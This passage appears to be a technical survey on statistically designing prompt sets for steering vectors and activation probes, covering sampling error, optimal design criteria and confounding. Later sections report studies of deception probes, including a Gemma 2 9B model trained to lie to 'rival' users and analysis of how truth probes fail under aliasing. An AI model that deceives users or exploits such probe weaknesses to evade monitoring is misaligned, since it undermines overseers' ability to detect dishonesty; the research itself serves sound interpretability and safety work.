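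These cosines overstate how close the subset vectors are to θ, because each subset is part of the reference and shares some of its error. Let c(n) be the expected cosine between θ and a vector from n pairs. The vectors from random subsets scatter around the reference v_N, not around θ, so the product of a subset vector with the reference is about ‖v_N‖² ≈ L + T/N. Dividing by the two lengths gives

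measured cosine ≈ √((L + T/N) / (L + T/n)) = c(n) / c(N).

Since c(N) is below 1, the measured cosine is higher than c(n). With T/L = 25, subsets of 100 pairs from a 500-pair reference would give a cosine of 0.92, compared with a true value of 0.89. A separate reference of 500 pairs would give 0.87, which is too low, because the error in that reference would also reduce the cosine.

The overlap matters most when the signal is weak. If the differences were pure noise, with L = 0, subsets of 100 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.45 with the reference, and subsets of 150 about 0.55. But for most of Braun's datasets the correction is small. A measured cosine above 0.95 at 150 pairs implies a T/L below about 24 and a true cosine of at least 0.93.

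Braun and colleagues found a cosine of more than 0.99 between vectors from redrawn training sets of 200 to 500 questions. Overlap probably raised this figure too, since each dataset has only 1,000 questions. But even without overlap, two sets of 250 pairs would give vectors with a cosine of 0.91 at T/L = 25. Their conclusion therefore still holds, because sampling error cannot explain cosines as low as 0.07 between prompt types.

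The lengths of the differences give another estimate of T/L, because the expected squared length of a difference is L + T. In the most steerable datasets, a single difference was on average about twice as long as the steering vector, which implies a T/L of roughly 3. In the least steerable ones, it was on average more than four times as long, which implies a T/L of at least 15.

### Does agreement between pairs predict steering?

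Braun found that a dataset's activations could predict how well steering would work. One predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Their vectors also converged faster, but this is hardly separate evidence, because agreement and convergence speed both depend on T/L. Directional agreement is roughly the cosine formula with n = 1, which gives 0.50 for T/L = 3 and 0.25 for T/L = 15.

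The other predictor is separability, which Braun measured with the discriminability index d′. This is the distance between the positive and negative means divided by the typical standard deviation of the two groups along the line through those means. It therefore reflects only variation along the steering direction, whereas T reflects variation in every direction. Steering was also stronger and more reliable when d′ was higher.

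*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends these results to six newer models and 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. It defines steerability as the rate at which the average logit difference rises with the steering multiplier. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, ‖v‖²/(T₊ + T₋), which estimates L/T for unpaired prompts. The ratio's correlation with steerability across models, datasets and layers was 0.76. It was 0.74 after allowing for differences between layers, and also 0.74 after allowing for differences between datasets.

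The paper suggests that the ratio works because it tracks how well the vector recovers the true direction. In synthetic data with a known direction, the rank correlation between the ratio and recovery was 0.91. The cosine formula predicts a close relationship here, because every synthetic set had 400 pairs and recovery then depends mainly on L/T. But sampling error is unlikely to explain the poor steering in Braun's least steerable datasets, which are real data, because at T/L = 15 a vector from 250 pairs already has a cosine of 0.97 with θ. A better explanation is that the questions need different shifts, so no single vector suits them all and more pairs would not help.

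High agreement does not guarantee good steering either. When Braun put instructions before the questions and left out the supplied answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the reference in most datasets. That implies a T/L of about 1, yet these vectors steered no better than the others. Braun wrote the instructions for each dataset, not for each question, so some of the agreement probably reflects wording the prompts shared.

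### A study that found no relationship

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, from personality traits to impersonating public figures. They computed each vector at layer 15, using five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions each. GPT-4.1 judged the steered replies. The correlation between the separation of positive and negative examples and the average trait score was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero.

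The disagreement most likely arises because Bas and Novak measured a different kind of separation. They used the size of the average difference and did not account for how much the differences vary. On that measure, a behaviour with L = 4 and T = 100 looks more promising than one with L = 1 and T = 3, even though its T/L is 25 rather than 3. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* also tried squared length alone on its persona datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B, squared length had a correlation of −0.03 with steerability, compared with 0.70 for the signal-to-noise ratio.

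This cannot be the whole explanation, because squared length alone reached correlations of 0.60 to 0.72 in the four Qwen and Gemma models. Even in Llama 3.1 8B, its rank correlation was 0.49, whereas Bas and Novak found −0.12. It is also unclear what they measured, because they describe separation once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait expression between the examples. If they used trait expression, their result is not evidence about the geometry.

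They also measure success differently, using the trait score after steering rather than the change from the unsteered model, so a behaviour the model already shows can score well even if the vector does little. Scores also depended heavily on the type of behaviour, averaging 90.8 for personality traits and 51.4 for public figures, and such gaps between types could hide a relationship within each type.

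Another possibility is that layer 15 was wrong for some behaviours. Robertson and colleagues argue that using a fixed layer and strength makes a badly tuned vector look like a weak direction. They searched for the best layer and strength for each concept and had a language model judge free-text replies. Concepts whose directions varied more across contexts scored lower at their best settings, with a correlation of −0.46. But Braun also used a fixed layer and found that agreement predicted success, so a fixed layer does not necessarily remove the relationship.

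Moving from multiple choice to free text may weaken the relationship, but it does not remove it. In free text, Robertson and colleagues found a correlation clearly weaker than the 0.76 from multiple choice. Hundia and colleagues used d′ to choose a layer for each behaviour. In free text, with activations averaged over the reply, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 89% of the improvement available at the best layer, compared with 83% in multiple choice. This result is about choosing a layer for a given behaviour, so it is not evidence about which behaviours will steer well.

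### Larger sets and stronger steering

Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples used to compute each vector and tried steering strengths from 1 to 10. Vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths. Vectors from larger sets kept improving as the strength rose, and the replies deteriorated at higher strengths than they did with small sets. They plot this result only for a vegan persona. They report that the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the sets grew, even though steering improved.

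If the raw difference is the length of the vector, the sampling formula predicts both findings. The expected length of v is about √(L + T/n). At T/L = 25, a vector from ten pairs is 1.9 times as long as θ, and one from 100 pairs is 1.1 times as long. So the smaller set gives a stronger push at the same multiplier, but most of the extra push is noise. The error in v is 1.6 times as long as θ with ten pairs and half as long with 100.

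A larger set of prompts may allow a higher multiplier because its vector points in a better direction, or simply because the vector is shorter. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length before steering would separate the two effects.

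## Optimal design applied to prompts

Two prompt sets of the same size can estimate a direction with very different precision. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) explain in *Optimal experimental design* that choosing the better set in advance always requires a statistical model, because the researcher has to predict how useful an observation will be before making it. For prompts, the simplest model treats an activation as a sum of separate contributions from behaviour, topic and format.

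### An additive model of the activation

Suppose a researcher describes each prompt with three codes. Let b be +1 if the behaviour is present and −1 if it is absent, let t be +1 for politics and −1 for research, and let f be +1 for lettered answers and −1 for free text. The model for the activation is

a = μ + bβ + tτ + fφ + ε.

Here μ is the average activation, and β, τ and φ are the effects of behaviour, topic and format. All four are vectors with as many entries as the activation. The noise ε covers everything else about the prompt. Going from b = −1 to b = +1 changes the activation by 2β on average, so the behavioural direction is 2β.

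Now put the codes of prompt i into a short list, xᵢ = (1, b, t, f). The information matrix of a set of n prompts is

M = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Each entry of M is the average product of two codes, so M is a four-by-four matrix regardless of the activation's length. The researcher can compute it before running any prompts. If each code is +1 on half the prompts and no two codes are correlated, M is the identity matrix.

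To pick out the quantity of interest, let c hold the weight of each effect in it. For the behavioural direction, c = (0, 2, 0, 0). If the researcher fits the model by least squares, the variance of the estimate for one entry of the activation is (σ²/n) cᵀM⁻¹c, where σ² is the noise variance of that entry. The entries have different noise variances, but they all share the factor cᵀM⁻¹c. Adding them up gives

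expected squared error = (S/n) cᵀM⁻¹c,

where S is the total noise variance, summed over all entries.

The best design is therefore the one that minimises cᵀM⁻¹c, whether the direction has one entry or 4,096. Weighting the entries by how much they matter for the model's output doesn't change the best design, because it changes S but not cᵀM⁻¹c. With a balanced, uncorrelated design, cᵀM⁻¹c is 4 and the error is 4S/n, the same as for the ordinary difference of means with n/2 prompts on each side.

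The formula assumes that noise is independent across prompts and equally large for every prompt. Contrastive pairs violate independence because the two prompts share a question, but the question's effect cancels in the difference between them. The formula therefore still holds if S includes only the remaining noise.

### What correlated prompts cost

Suppose a researcher has 400 prompts for estimating a sycophancy direction, and most of the sycophantic ones are about politics:

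| | Politics | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 190 | 10 |
| Not sycophantic | 10 | 190 |

The correlation between the behaviour code and the topic code is r = 0.9. Leaving format aside, the part of M for behaviour and topic has ones on the diagonal and r elsewhere, and inverting it gives

cᵀM⁻¹c = 4 / (1 − r²).

The correlation therefore multiplies the variance of the topic-adjusted direction by 1/(1 − r²), which statisticians call the variance inflation factor. At r = 0.9 this factor is about 5.3, so the researcher would need some 2,100 prompts to match the precision of 400 prompts without the correlation. The variance increases because adjusting for topic means comparing sycophantic with non-sycophantic prompts on the same topic, and each of those comparisons has only ten prompts on one side.

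A correlation of r = 0.5 multiplies the variance by only 1.33, but r = 0.99 multiplies it by 50. At r = 1 the matrix has no inverse, and no estimate can separate the two effects. Ignoring topic avoids the extra variance, but the difference of means then includes nine-tenths of the difference between politics and research.

### Five criteria

A design can estimate some effects well and others badly, so the researcher has to decide which errors matter. Huan and colleagues review the standard criteria, each known by a letter.

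| Criterion | Quantity to minimise | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| D | the determinant of M⁻¹ | the volume of the region that probably contains all the effects together |
| A | the trace of M⁻¹ | the average variance of the effects |
| E | the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹ | the variance of the worst-estimated combination of effects, among combinations of equal length |
| G | the maximum of xᵀM⁻¹x over all permitted x | the largest variance of a predicted activation |
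| c | cᵀM⁻¹c | the variance of one chosen combination |

For a single steering vector, c-optimality is the natural choice, because the effects of topic and format matter only if they interfere with estimating the effect of behaviour. D-optimality suits a researcher who wants to estimate all the effects. Recoding the factors, say from −1 and +1 to 0 and 1, does not change the D-optimal design, though it can change the A- and E-optimal ones.

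In this theory, a design is the share of prompts given to each combination of behaviour and topic, such as 25% for each of four combinations. Allowing the shares to take any fractional value makes the mathematics easier, but the number of prompts for each combination must then be rounded to a whole number.

### The equivalence theorem

In 1960 Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that D- and G-optimality select the same designs. For a model with k effects (counting the average), *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) states the theorem as the equivalence of three conditions:

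1. The design maximises the determinant of M.
2. The design minimises the maximum of xᵀM⁻¹x.
3. The maximum of xᵀM⁻¹x equals k.

The average of xᵀM⁻¹x over the prompts in a design is k, so the maximum is at least k. If some combination of codes has a value above k, moving a little of the budget to that combination increases the determinant. A design with the largest possible determinant therefore has no such combination, and its maximum is k.

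*The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that this result lets a researcher check a proposed design without comparing it with every alternative. The sycophancy example has an average, a behaviour effect and a topic effect, so k = 3. If all four combinations have equal shares, xᵀM⁻¹x is 3 for each and the design is optimal. In the set with r = 0.9, the value is about 2.05 for the two common combinations and 21 for the two rare ones. Because 21 exceeds k, this design is not optimal, and the rare combinations need more prompts. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, note that repeatedly adding observations where this variance is largest leads to the D-optimal design.

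### Dividing prompts between the two classes

So far the noise has been equally large in both classes. If activations vary more when the behaviour is present, the positive class needs more prompts. With n₁ positive and n₂ negative prompts, and noise standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the squared error of the difference of means is

σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂.

For a fixed total number of prompts, the variance σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂ is smallest when n₁/n₂ = σ₁/σ₂. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 for positive prompts and 1 for negative prompts, and the budget is 300 prompts. An even split gives a variance of 4/150 + 1/150 = 0.0333, while 200 positive and 100 negative prompts give 4/200 + 1/100 = 0.0300, which is 10% lower.

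The same example shows how much the choice of criterion can matter. Here the effects are the two class means.

| Criterion | Positive prompts | Negative prompts | Squared error of the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 150 | 150 | 0.0333 |
| A and c | 200 | 100 | 0.0300 |
| E and G | 240 | 60 | 0.0333 |

D-optimality ignores the difference in noise because it depends on the product of the two variances, which is smallest for an even split whatever the standard deviations are. E- and G-optimality care only about the worse-estimated mean, so they go too far in the other direction. (D and G disagree here because the equivalence theorem assumes equal noise. With unequal noise, it holds if the researcher divides each prediction variance by the noise variance at that point.)

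A 10% reduction in error is modest, and a wrong guess about which class is noisier can raise the error by more than a right guess lowers it. With 100 positive and 200 negative prompts, the error would be 0.045, which is 35% higher than with an even split. An uneven split also leaves some prompts without a partner. Pairing can reduce the error by far more than 10%, so a researcher who can write pairs should usually use an even split of paired prompts.

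### Few positive examples and thousands of negative ones

How prompts are divided between the two classes matters more when one class is scarce. For example, verified cases of a model deceiving its users are rare, while ordinary conversations are very easy to collect. If both classes are equally noisy, ten positive and ten negative examples give a squared error of 0.2σ². Raising the number of negatives to 1,750 reduces this to about 0.1σ². Extra negatives can therefore at most halve the error, the same gain as doubling both classes.

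Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested this kind of imbalance in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise spam emails, using either 1,750 legitimate emails or the same number of legitimate emails as spam emails. They did the same for dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B, with 340 honest answers as the larger negative set. The test sets were balanced. They measured AUROC and recall, the share of positive examples that a probe detects when its threshold allows 1% false alarms. The table gives the average gain from the larger negative set for the five best probes.

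| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages (trained on emails) | 1 to 10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages (trained on emails) | 50 to 150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

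The AUROC results fit the formula well. Halving the error helps a probe with five positive examples, but a probe with a hundred has little error left to remove. The gain did not clearly carry over to text messages. This is also to be expected, because more legitimate emails improve the estimate of the average legitimate email but contain no information about how text messages differ from emails.

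Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried to make up for the shortage by having GPT-4o mini write more spam. Doubling the positives raised the AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse on average. The decline was marked for the probe that compares each text with the two class means, the closest of their probes to a difference of means. They suggest that generated examples with little variety pull the mean of the positive class away from where it should be. If so, the generated spam dominates the prompt distribution and changes the estimand.

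Spam is an easy concept for a language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge, so a probe for subtle deception could require many more positives. The argument for using easily collected negatives holds however many positives are required, as long as those negatives resemble the ones the probe will be used on.

### Designs for probes

In the additive model, the researcher sets the behaviour and observes the activation. A probe reverses these roles: activations become the inputs and the label becomes the outcome. A logistic probe models the probability p that a text is positive through

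log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w·a,

where a is the activation and w is the direction to estimate. The information in a label now depends on how predictable it is. Each text contributes in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A text that the right probe would classify with near certainty therefore adds very little.

With a single input x, the model is log(p/(1 − p)) = θ₀ + θ₁x. Atkinson and Woods show that the D-optimal design puts half the observations where p is 0.176 and half where p is 0.824. For θ₀ = 0 and θ₁ = 1, these points are x = ±1.54. Texts at the boundary, where p = 0.5, have the most informative individual labels, but texts that all sit at the same x can't be used to estimate how quickly p changes. Moving two groups of texts apart makes the slope easier to estimate, but it also makes each label easier to predict and therefore less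 informative. Linear regression has no such trade-off, so the D-optimal design for a line puts half the observations at each end of the permitted range.

Finding these two points requires knowing θ₀ and θ₁, which the researcher is trying to estimate. *Optimal one and two-stage designs for the logistic regression model* (1995) remarks that if the parameters were known, there would be no need for an experiment. Atkinson and Woods calculate how much efficiency a design loses when it is based on a wrong guess about the slope. Efficiency is precision relative to the best design, so a design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many observations to match the best design's precision.

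| True slope | Design for slope 0.5 | Design for slope 1 | Design for slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 74.5% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 57.6% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 57.6% | 100% |

If a researcher guesses a slope of 0.5 when it is really 2, the chosen texts will be so extreme that nearly every label is predictable, and the researcher will need about 17 times as many texts as with the correct slope. Guessing 2 when the slope is really 0.5 requires 2.4 times as many. A researcher who is unsure should therefore choose texts closer to the boundary. Atkinson and Woods also describe designs that do well on average over a range of plausible slopes, or in the worst case within that range. These designs typically use more than two points. The researcher can also re-estimate the slope as labels come in and use the new estimate to choose the next texts.

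This theory applies when the researcher chooses texts first and learns the labels later, for example when a judge decides whether a model's unprompted reply was deceptive. If an instruction to lie fixes the label in advance, the researcher chooses how many examples of each class to collect, and the allocation formula above is more useful.

A researcher can choose prompts but cannot place a real activation at an exact point, so in practice the design is a selection from a pool of candidates. M also has no inverse when each activation has more entries than there are texts. Huan and colleagues describe Bayesian versions of the criteria, which add prior information about the parameters to M so that the inverse exists. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies D-optimality to the closely related problem of training reward models, which score a language model's replies by how much people would like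 them. The model there is also logistic, its inputs are differences between the internal features of two replies, and the method chooses which pairs of replies people should compare.

### G-optimal choice of in-context examples

The closest use of these criteria on prompts is in choosing in-context examples, which are solved examples placed in a prompt to show a language model what to do. In *Optimal Design for Adaptive In-Context Prompt Tuning in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) select a few such examples from a large unlabelled pool, with labels available only for those selected. Their algorithm represents each example as a list of features x. To approximate G-optimality, it repeatedly adds the example that most reduces the largest value of xᵀΣx over the test questions, where Σ is a version of M⁻¹ that includes prior information.

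The formula does not contain the labels, for the same reason that a researcher can compute M before running any prompts. Mukherjee and colleagues note that the selection stays the same if each label is a vector, such as an activation. A researcher could therefore use the method almost unchanged to choose elicitation prompts for a direction, with the direction's intended uses as the test questions.

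The tests of G-optimal selection used five examples and 20 test questions at a time, on three models from Mistral 7B to Falcon 40B. On language tasks, such as guessing a film's genre from its title, G-optimal selection had a lower error rate than random selection in eight of nine comparisons. With Falcon 40B, the error rate on film genres was 38% with G-optimal selection and 55% with random selection. On standard tables of numerical data, G-optimal selection had a lower error rate in five of twelve comparisons, a higher one in five and the same one in two. The error rates also varied widely between the ten trials of each experiment, so only the overall pattern on the language tasks provides much evidence.

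Picking the examples most similar to the test questions did much worse on the language tasks, with an error of 62% on film genres in Falcon 40B. Similar examples tend to repeat each other, whereas adding an example does little to improve the G-criterion if the prompt already contains its information.

### When the model is wrong

The main objection to optimal designs is that they are optimal only if the fitted model is right. *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design* (Box and Draper, 1959) divides error into variance error, which comes from sampling, and bias error, which arises because the fitted model cannot represent the truth. Most earlier work on design had considered only variance error.

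Their simplest example is a straight line fitted for x between −1 and 1 when the true relationship is slightly curved. If the line were correct, the researcher should place observations as far from the centre as possible. But suppose the true relationship is y = x². Observations at −1 and 1 all equal 1, so the fitted line is flat at 1 and misses the dip in the middle. Its average squared error over the range is 0.53. Spreading the observations evenly gives a flat line at 1/3 and reduces the average squared error to 0.09, but triples the variance of the slope. The researcher also can't detect the curve from observations at only two points, because a straight line always fits two points perfectly.

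Box and Draper then asked how widely to spread the observations when both kinds of error are present. They measured spread as the root mean square distance from the centre, which is 1 for the two-point design and 0.58 for an even spread.

| Relative size of the errors | Best spread |
|---|---|
| Variance only | as wide as possible |
| Variance four times the bias | 0.72 |
| Variance and bias equal | 0.62 |
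| Bias only | 0.58 |

Even when variance contributes four times as much to the error as bias, the best design is much closer to the one that minimizes bias alone than to the one that minimizes variance alone. Box and Draper concluded that a researcher who had to neglect one of them might do better to neglect variance.

Prompts raise the same problem. If x is how blatant a lie is, the efficient design uses only plain truths and outrageous lies. The researcher then learns about white lies only if activations change linearly between those extremes. When factors have only two settings, as topic and format do in the additive model, the corresponding danger is that the effect of the behaviour may depend on the topic or format, which is called an interaction.

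Braun's experiments give good evidence of such interactions. Their seven prompt types cover every combination of three components except the one with none. This design is nearly ideal for an additive model, because leaving out the eighth combination raises the variance of each component's estimated effect by only 9%. But an additive model implies that the difference between positive and negative activations is the same for every prompt type. In the experiments, the vectors from different types pointed in clearly different directions.

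*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured interactions directly. The researchers gave the model the months in which an event starts and ends, then a third month, and had it name the month that would complete an equally long interval. They varied the three given months independently and split the final activation into an average, an effect of each month alone, and the interactions. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, removing the three-way interaction sharply reduced accuracy. Keeping only the average and that interaction made the model more accurate than leaving the activation intact. An additive model would have treated this interaction as noise, even though it carries the answer. The task is an extreme case because the correct month depends on the combination by construction, and a trait such as formality need not work this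 way.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) ran a less extreme test in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*. They gave six models the same texts or images under two different instructions, for instance asking for a story's topic and then for its emotion. Under the additive model, changing the instruction should shift every activation by the same vector. A common shift, combined with a rotation and a uniform change of scale, explained much of the difference and moved the model's answers towards those for the second instruction. But they needed a more flexible map, which stretches and mixes the coordinates, to nearly reproduce how the second instruction grouped the inputs. The additive model is a reasonable first approximation, but it leaves out something the behaviour depends on.

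### Designs that allow for a wrong model

Robust design keeps the simple model but assumes that it is somewhat wrong. The researcher sets a limit on how far the truth may depart from the model, then looks for the design with the smallest worst-case error within that limit. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, trades variance against bias, either by minimising the variance subject to a cap on the worst-case bias or by minimising that bias subject to a cap on the variance. Both versions have the same solutions, which range from the minimum-variance design to a uniform design.

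For a straight line over 40 evenly spaced points, his formulas give the following values for the two ends of that range.

| Design | Variance | Worst-case squared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Half the observations at each end | 54 | 20 |
| Equal numbers at all 40 points | 80 | 1 |

Accepting 48% more variance reduces the worst-case squared bias by a factor of 20. When any value in an interval is possible, a design concentrated on a few points has no upper limit on its worst-case error, according to a proof by Wiens cited in *Jittering and Clustering* (2023). *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators* (2021) describes how to avoid this problem by drawing the points at random from a carefully chosen distribution. In *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models*, Hu and Wiens (2026) show that nearly the same designs remain optimal when least squares is replaced by estimators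 that give less weight to outliers. Such estimators would help if a few prompts produce bizarre activations.

A uniform design minimises the worst-case bias because Wiens defines the target as the line that best fits all 40 points, weighted equally. If the researcher cares more about some points than others, the least biased design weights the points accordingly. For a behavioural direction, the target is θ(Q), the direction for the prompts on which the researcher will use it, so the least biased design draws elicitation prompts in the same proportions as Q. This removes the mismatch θ(P) − θ(Q), however behaviour, topic and format interact.

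How much precision to give up for this depends on whether the mismatch or the sampling error is larger. For typical steering datasets, the mismatch is probably larger, because a few hundred pairs leave little sampling error. Covering the topics and formats of intended use then helps more than adjusting the shares to minimise variance. With only five verified examples of deception, sampling error is likely to be larger, so the efficient design for a simple model is better.

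## When the behaviour and something else vary together

A prompt set with the right mix of topics and formats can still give the wrong direction, for example when most of the sycophantic prompts are about politics and most of the others are about research. This is confounding, where some other feature, called a nuisance variable, is more common in one class than in the other. Aliasing is the extreme case, where the nuisance variable matches the behaviour on every prompt, so the two cannot be distinguished using the data.

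### The size of the bias

In the additive model, each class mean contains the effect of a nuisance variable in proportion to the share of prompts that have it. Subtracting one class mean from the other therefore gives, on average,

E[v] = 2β + Σⱼ mⱼηⱼ.

Here 2β is the effect of the behaviour, and ηⱼ is the change in activation when nuisance variable j is present. The imbalance mⱼ is the share of positive prompts with that variable minus the share of negative prompts with it.

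Suppose the behaviour shifts activations by (2, 0), and a political topic shifts them by (0, 3) compared with a research topic. If 80% of the positive prompts and 40% of the negative ones are about politics, the expected difference of means is (2, 0.4 × 3) = (2, 1.2), which has a cosine of 0.86 with the behaviour's own effect.

More prompts of the same kind do not reduce this bias, because it is part of the quantity being estimated. Even a small imbalance can matter if the nuisance effect is large. At an imbalance of 0.1, a variable whose effect vector is ten times as long as the behaviour's contributes as much to the estimate as the behaviour does. Contrastive pairs that share a question remove the imbalance in topic, but not in anything that changes along with the behaviour inside each pair, such as length when every positive reply is the longer one.

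Held-out prompts from the same source have the same imbalance, so testing on them won't reveal the problem. A confounded probe may even score better on them than an unconfounded one, because it can use two cues.

### A planted topic skew

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how a topic imbalance in the training examples affects steering. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which a steered model has to work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. They sorted the training examples into five topic clusters and built two sets of equal size. One set kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single cluster. Their steering vector was the target concept's mean activation minus the average of all the concepts' means.

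The skew lowered the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines a judge's ratings for concept, relevance and fluency. The skewed vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the component along that direction made up 72% of its squared length. Removing the known topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, slightly above the score without the skew.

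This recovery suggests that the concept was still in the vector, with topic added to it. Xenos and colleagues rescale every vector to the same length before choosing a strength, so a large topic component leaves less length for the concept. At a given strength, the part of the vector unrelated to topic had only about half of the vector's length. A higher strength would restore the concept but also add more topic. The experiment covers ten concepts and one severe skew, and milder imbalances should do less harm.

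### Truth and the prescribed answer

Researchers often train truth probes on contexts where the model is expected to be honest, then apply them where it may be lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why such a probe can fail even if the model's activations still contain the truth.

The experiment is a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who is either an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to bits changes on every trial, so the probe cannot succeed by learning a particular letter.

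| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so a truth probe fitted on those trials has the same weights as a probe fitted to the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1. A truth AUROC near 0 on these trials could mean that the probe tracks the prescribed answer.

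Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by rewarding it for honest answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial tested. Across three training runs, final-layer probes fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations.

The mixed probes had roughly 700 trials rather than 350, including rival trials labelled with the truth. The result shows that the true bit is still recoverable, but without a comparison at equal size, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from separating the labels. Adding only ally trials would not have separated the labels, because they are equal on every ally trial.

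Aliasing also makes it uncertain which of the two labels a probe will follow. The ally-only probes reached 1.000 at earlier layers and inverted only in the later ones. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth at the final layer.

The prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a retained copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe was then at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But the model lied on only some of the rival trials in that version, so that version does not fully reproduce the main result.

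The mixed direction was less effective for steering. In a model instructed to deceive, adding it at layer 32 at different strengths moved the share of truthful answers on rival trials with a true bit of 1 between 0.365 and 0.524. The ally-only direction moved that share between 0.161 and 0.929. A direction that includes the prescribed answer can influence the answer more, even though it measures the truth less well.

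### Refitted and frozen probes

Aliasing can make the same model look very different under slightly different prompts. Jayabahu tested 15 versions of the instruction about how to treat rivals on Llama 3.1 8B, without changing the model's weights. Refitting an ally-only probe for each of 14 versions gave truth scores on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted on the remaining version and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14.

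For one version, the refitted and frozen probes both classified held-out ally trials perfectly. On the same rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Someone who saw only the refitted score could conclude that the instruction had made the model hide the truth, when much of the difference came from the probe.

Freezing a probe isn't always better. A mixed probe that was fitted on the version with the bit stated and then frozen fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both scores helps separate a change in the probe from a change in the activations.

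### Crossing correctness with self-judgement

A factorial design removes aliasing by including every combination of the behaviour and the nuisance variable. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, uses one to test whether correctness probes detect that an answer is right or that the model judges it to be right. An ordinary probe could be detecting either, because models usually endorse their correct answers and reject their wrong ones.

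Lu sampled eight answers per question from four models with up to 14 billion parameters, and kept one correct and one wrong answer where both were available. Each model then judged its own answers. Lu kept only pairs in which both judgements were confident, and recorded the activations at the end of each answer, before the request for a judgement.

Let μ be the overall average, u the contribution of correctness, s that of self-judgement and z that of their interaction. The four cell means are

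A (correct, endorsed) = μ + u + s + z

B (correct, rejected) = μ + u − s − z

C (wrong, endorsed) = μ − u + s − z

D (wrong, rejected) = μ − u − s + z.

The usual contrast takes the cases where the two labels agree, and it equals A − D = 2u + 2s. This is the sum of the two main effects, so it cannot show how much either contributes. With all four cells, a researcher can estimate them separately:

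correctness = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2 = 2u

self-judgement = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2 = 2s.

Comparing all correct answers with all wrong ones still mixes correctness with the model's judgement of its own answers. On questions about film actors, Qwen2.5 7B endorsed 84% of its correct answers and 41% of its wrong ones. Because these rates differ by 0.43, the contrast includes 43% of the self-judgement effect, plus some of the interaction between correctness and self-judgement.

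The useful test is to compare cells B and C, because a direction that tracks correctness should rank B higher and one that tracks self-judgement should rank C higher. Along the usual contrast, the average score of C minus that of B is 4‖s‖² − 4‖u‖², so C scores higher on average whenever self-judgement has the larger effect. Even the simple correct-versus-wrong contrast ranked C above B in all eight tests across subjects, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

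Lu then fitted the two main effects on mathematics questions and tested them on film questions, and vice versa. Lu also tested the directions, without refitting, on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The scores in the table are for B and C cases only.

| Test | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|
| Between mathematics and films (8 tests) | 0.572 to 0.928 | 0.167 to 0.441 |
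| On MMLU and TruthfulQA (16 tests) | 0.544 to 0.823 | 0.206 to 0.487 |

The self-judgement direction transferred every time, while the correctness direction scored below chance in every transfer test. The correctness direction also scored below chance in seven of eight tests within a single subject, so a change of subject cannot fully explain its poor results.

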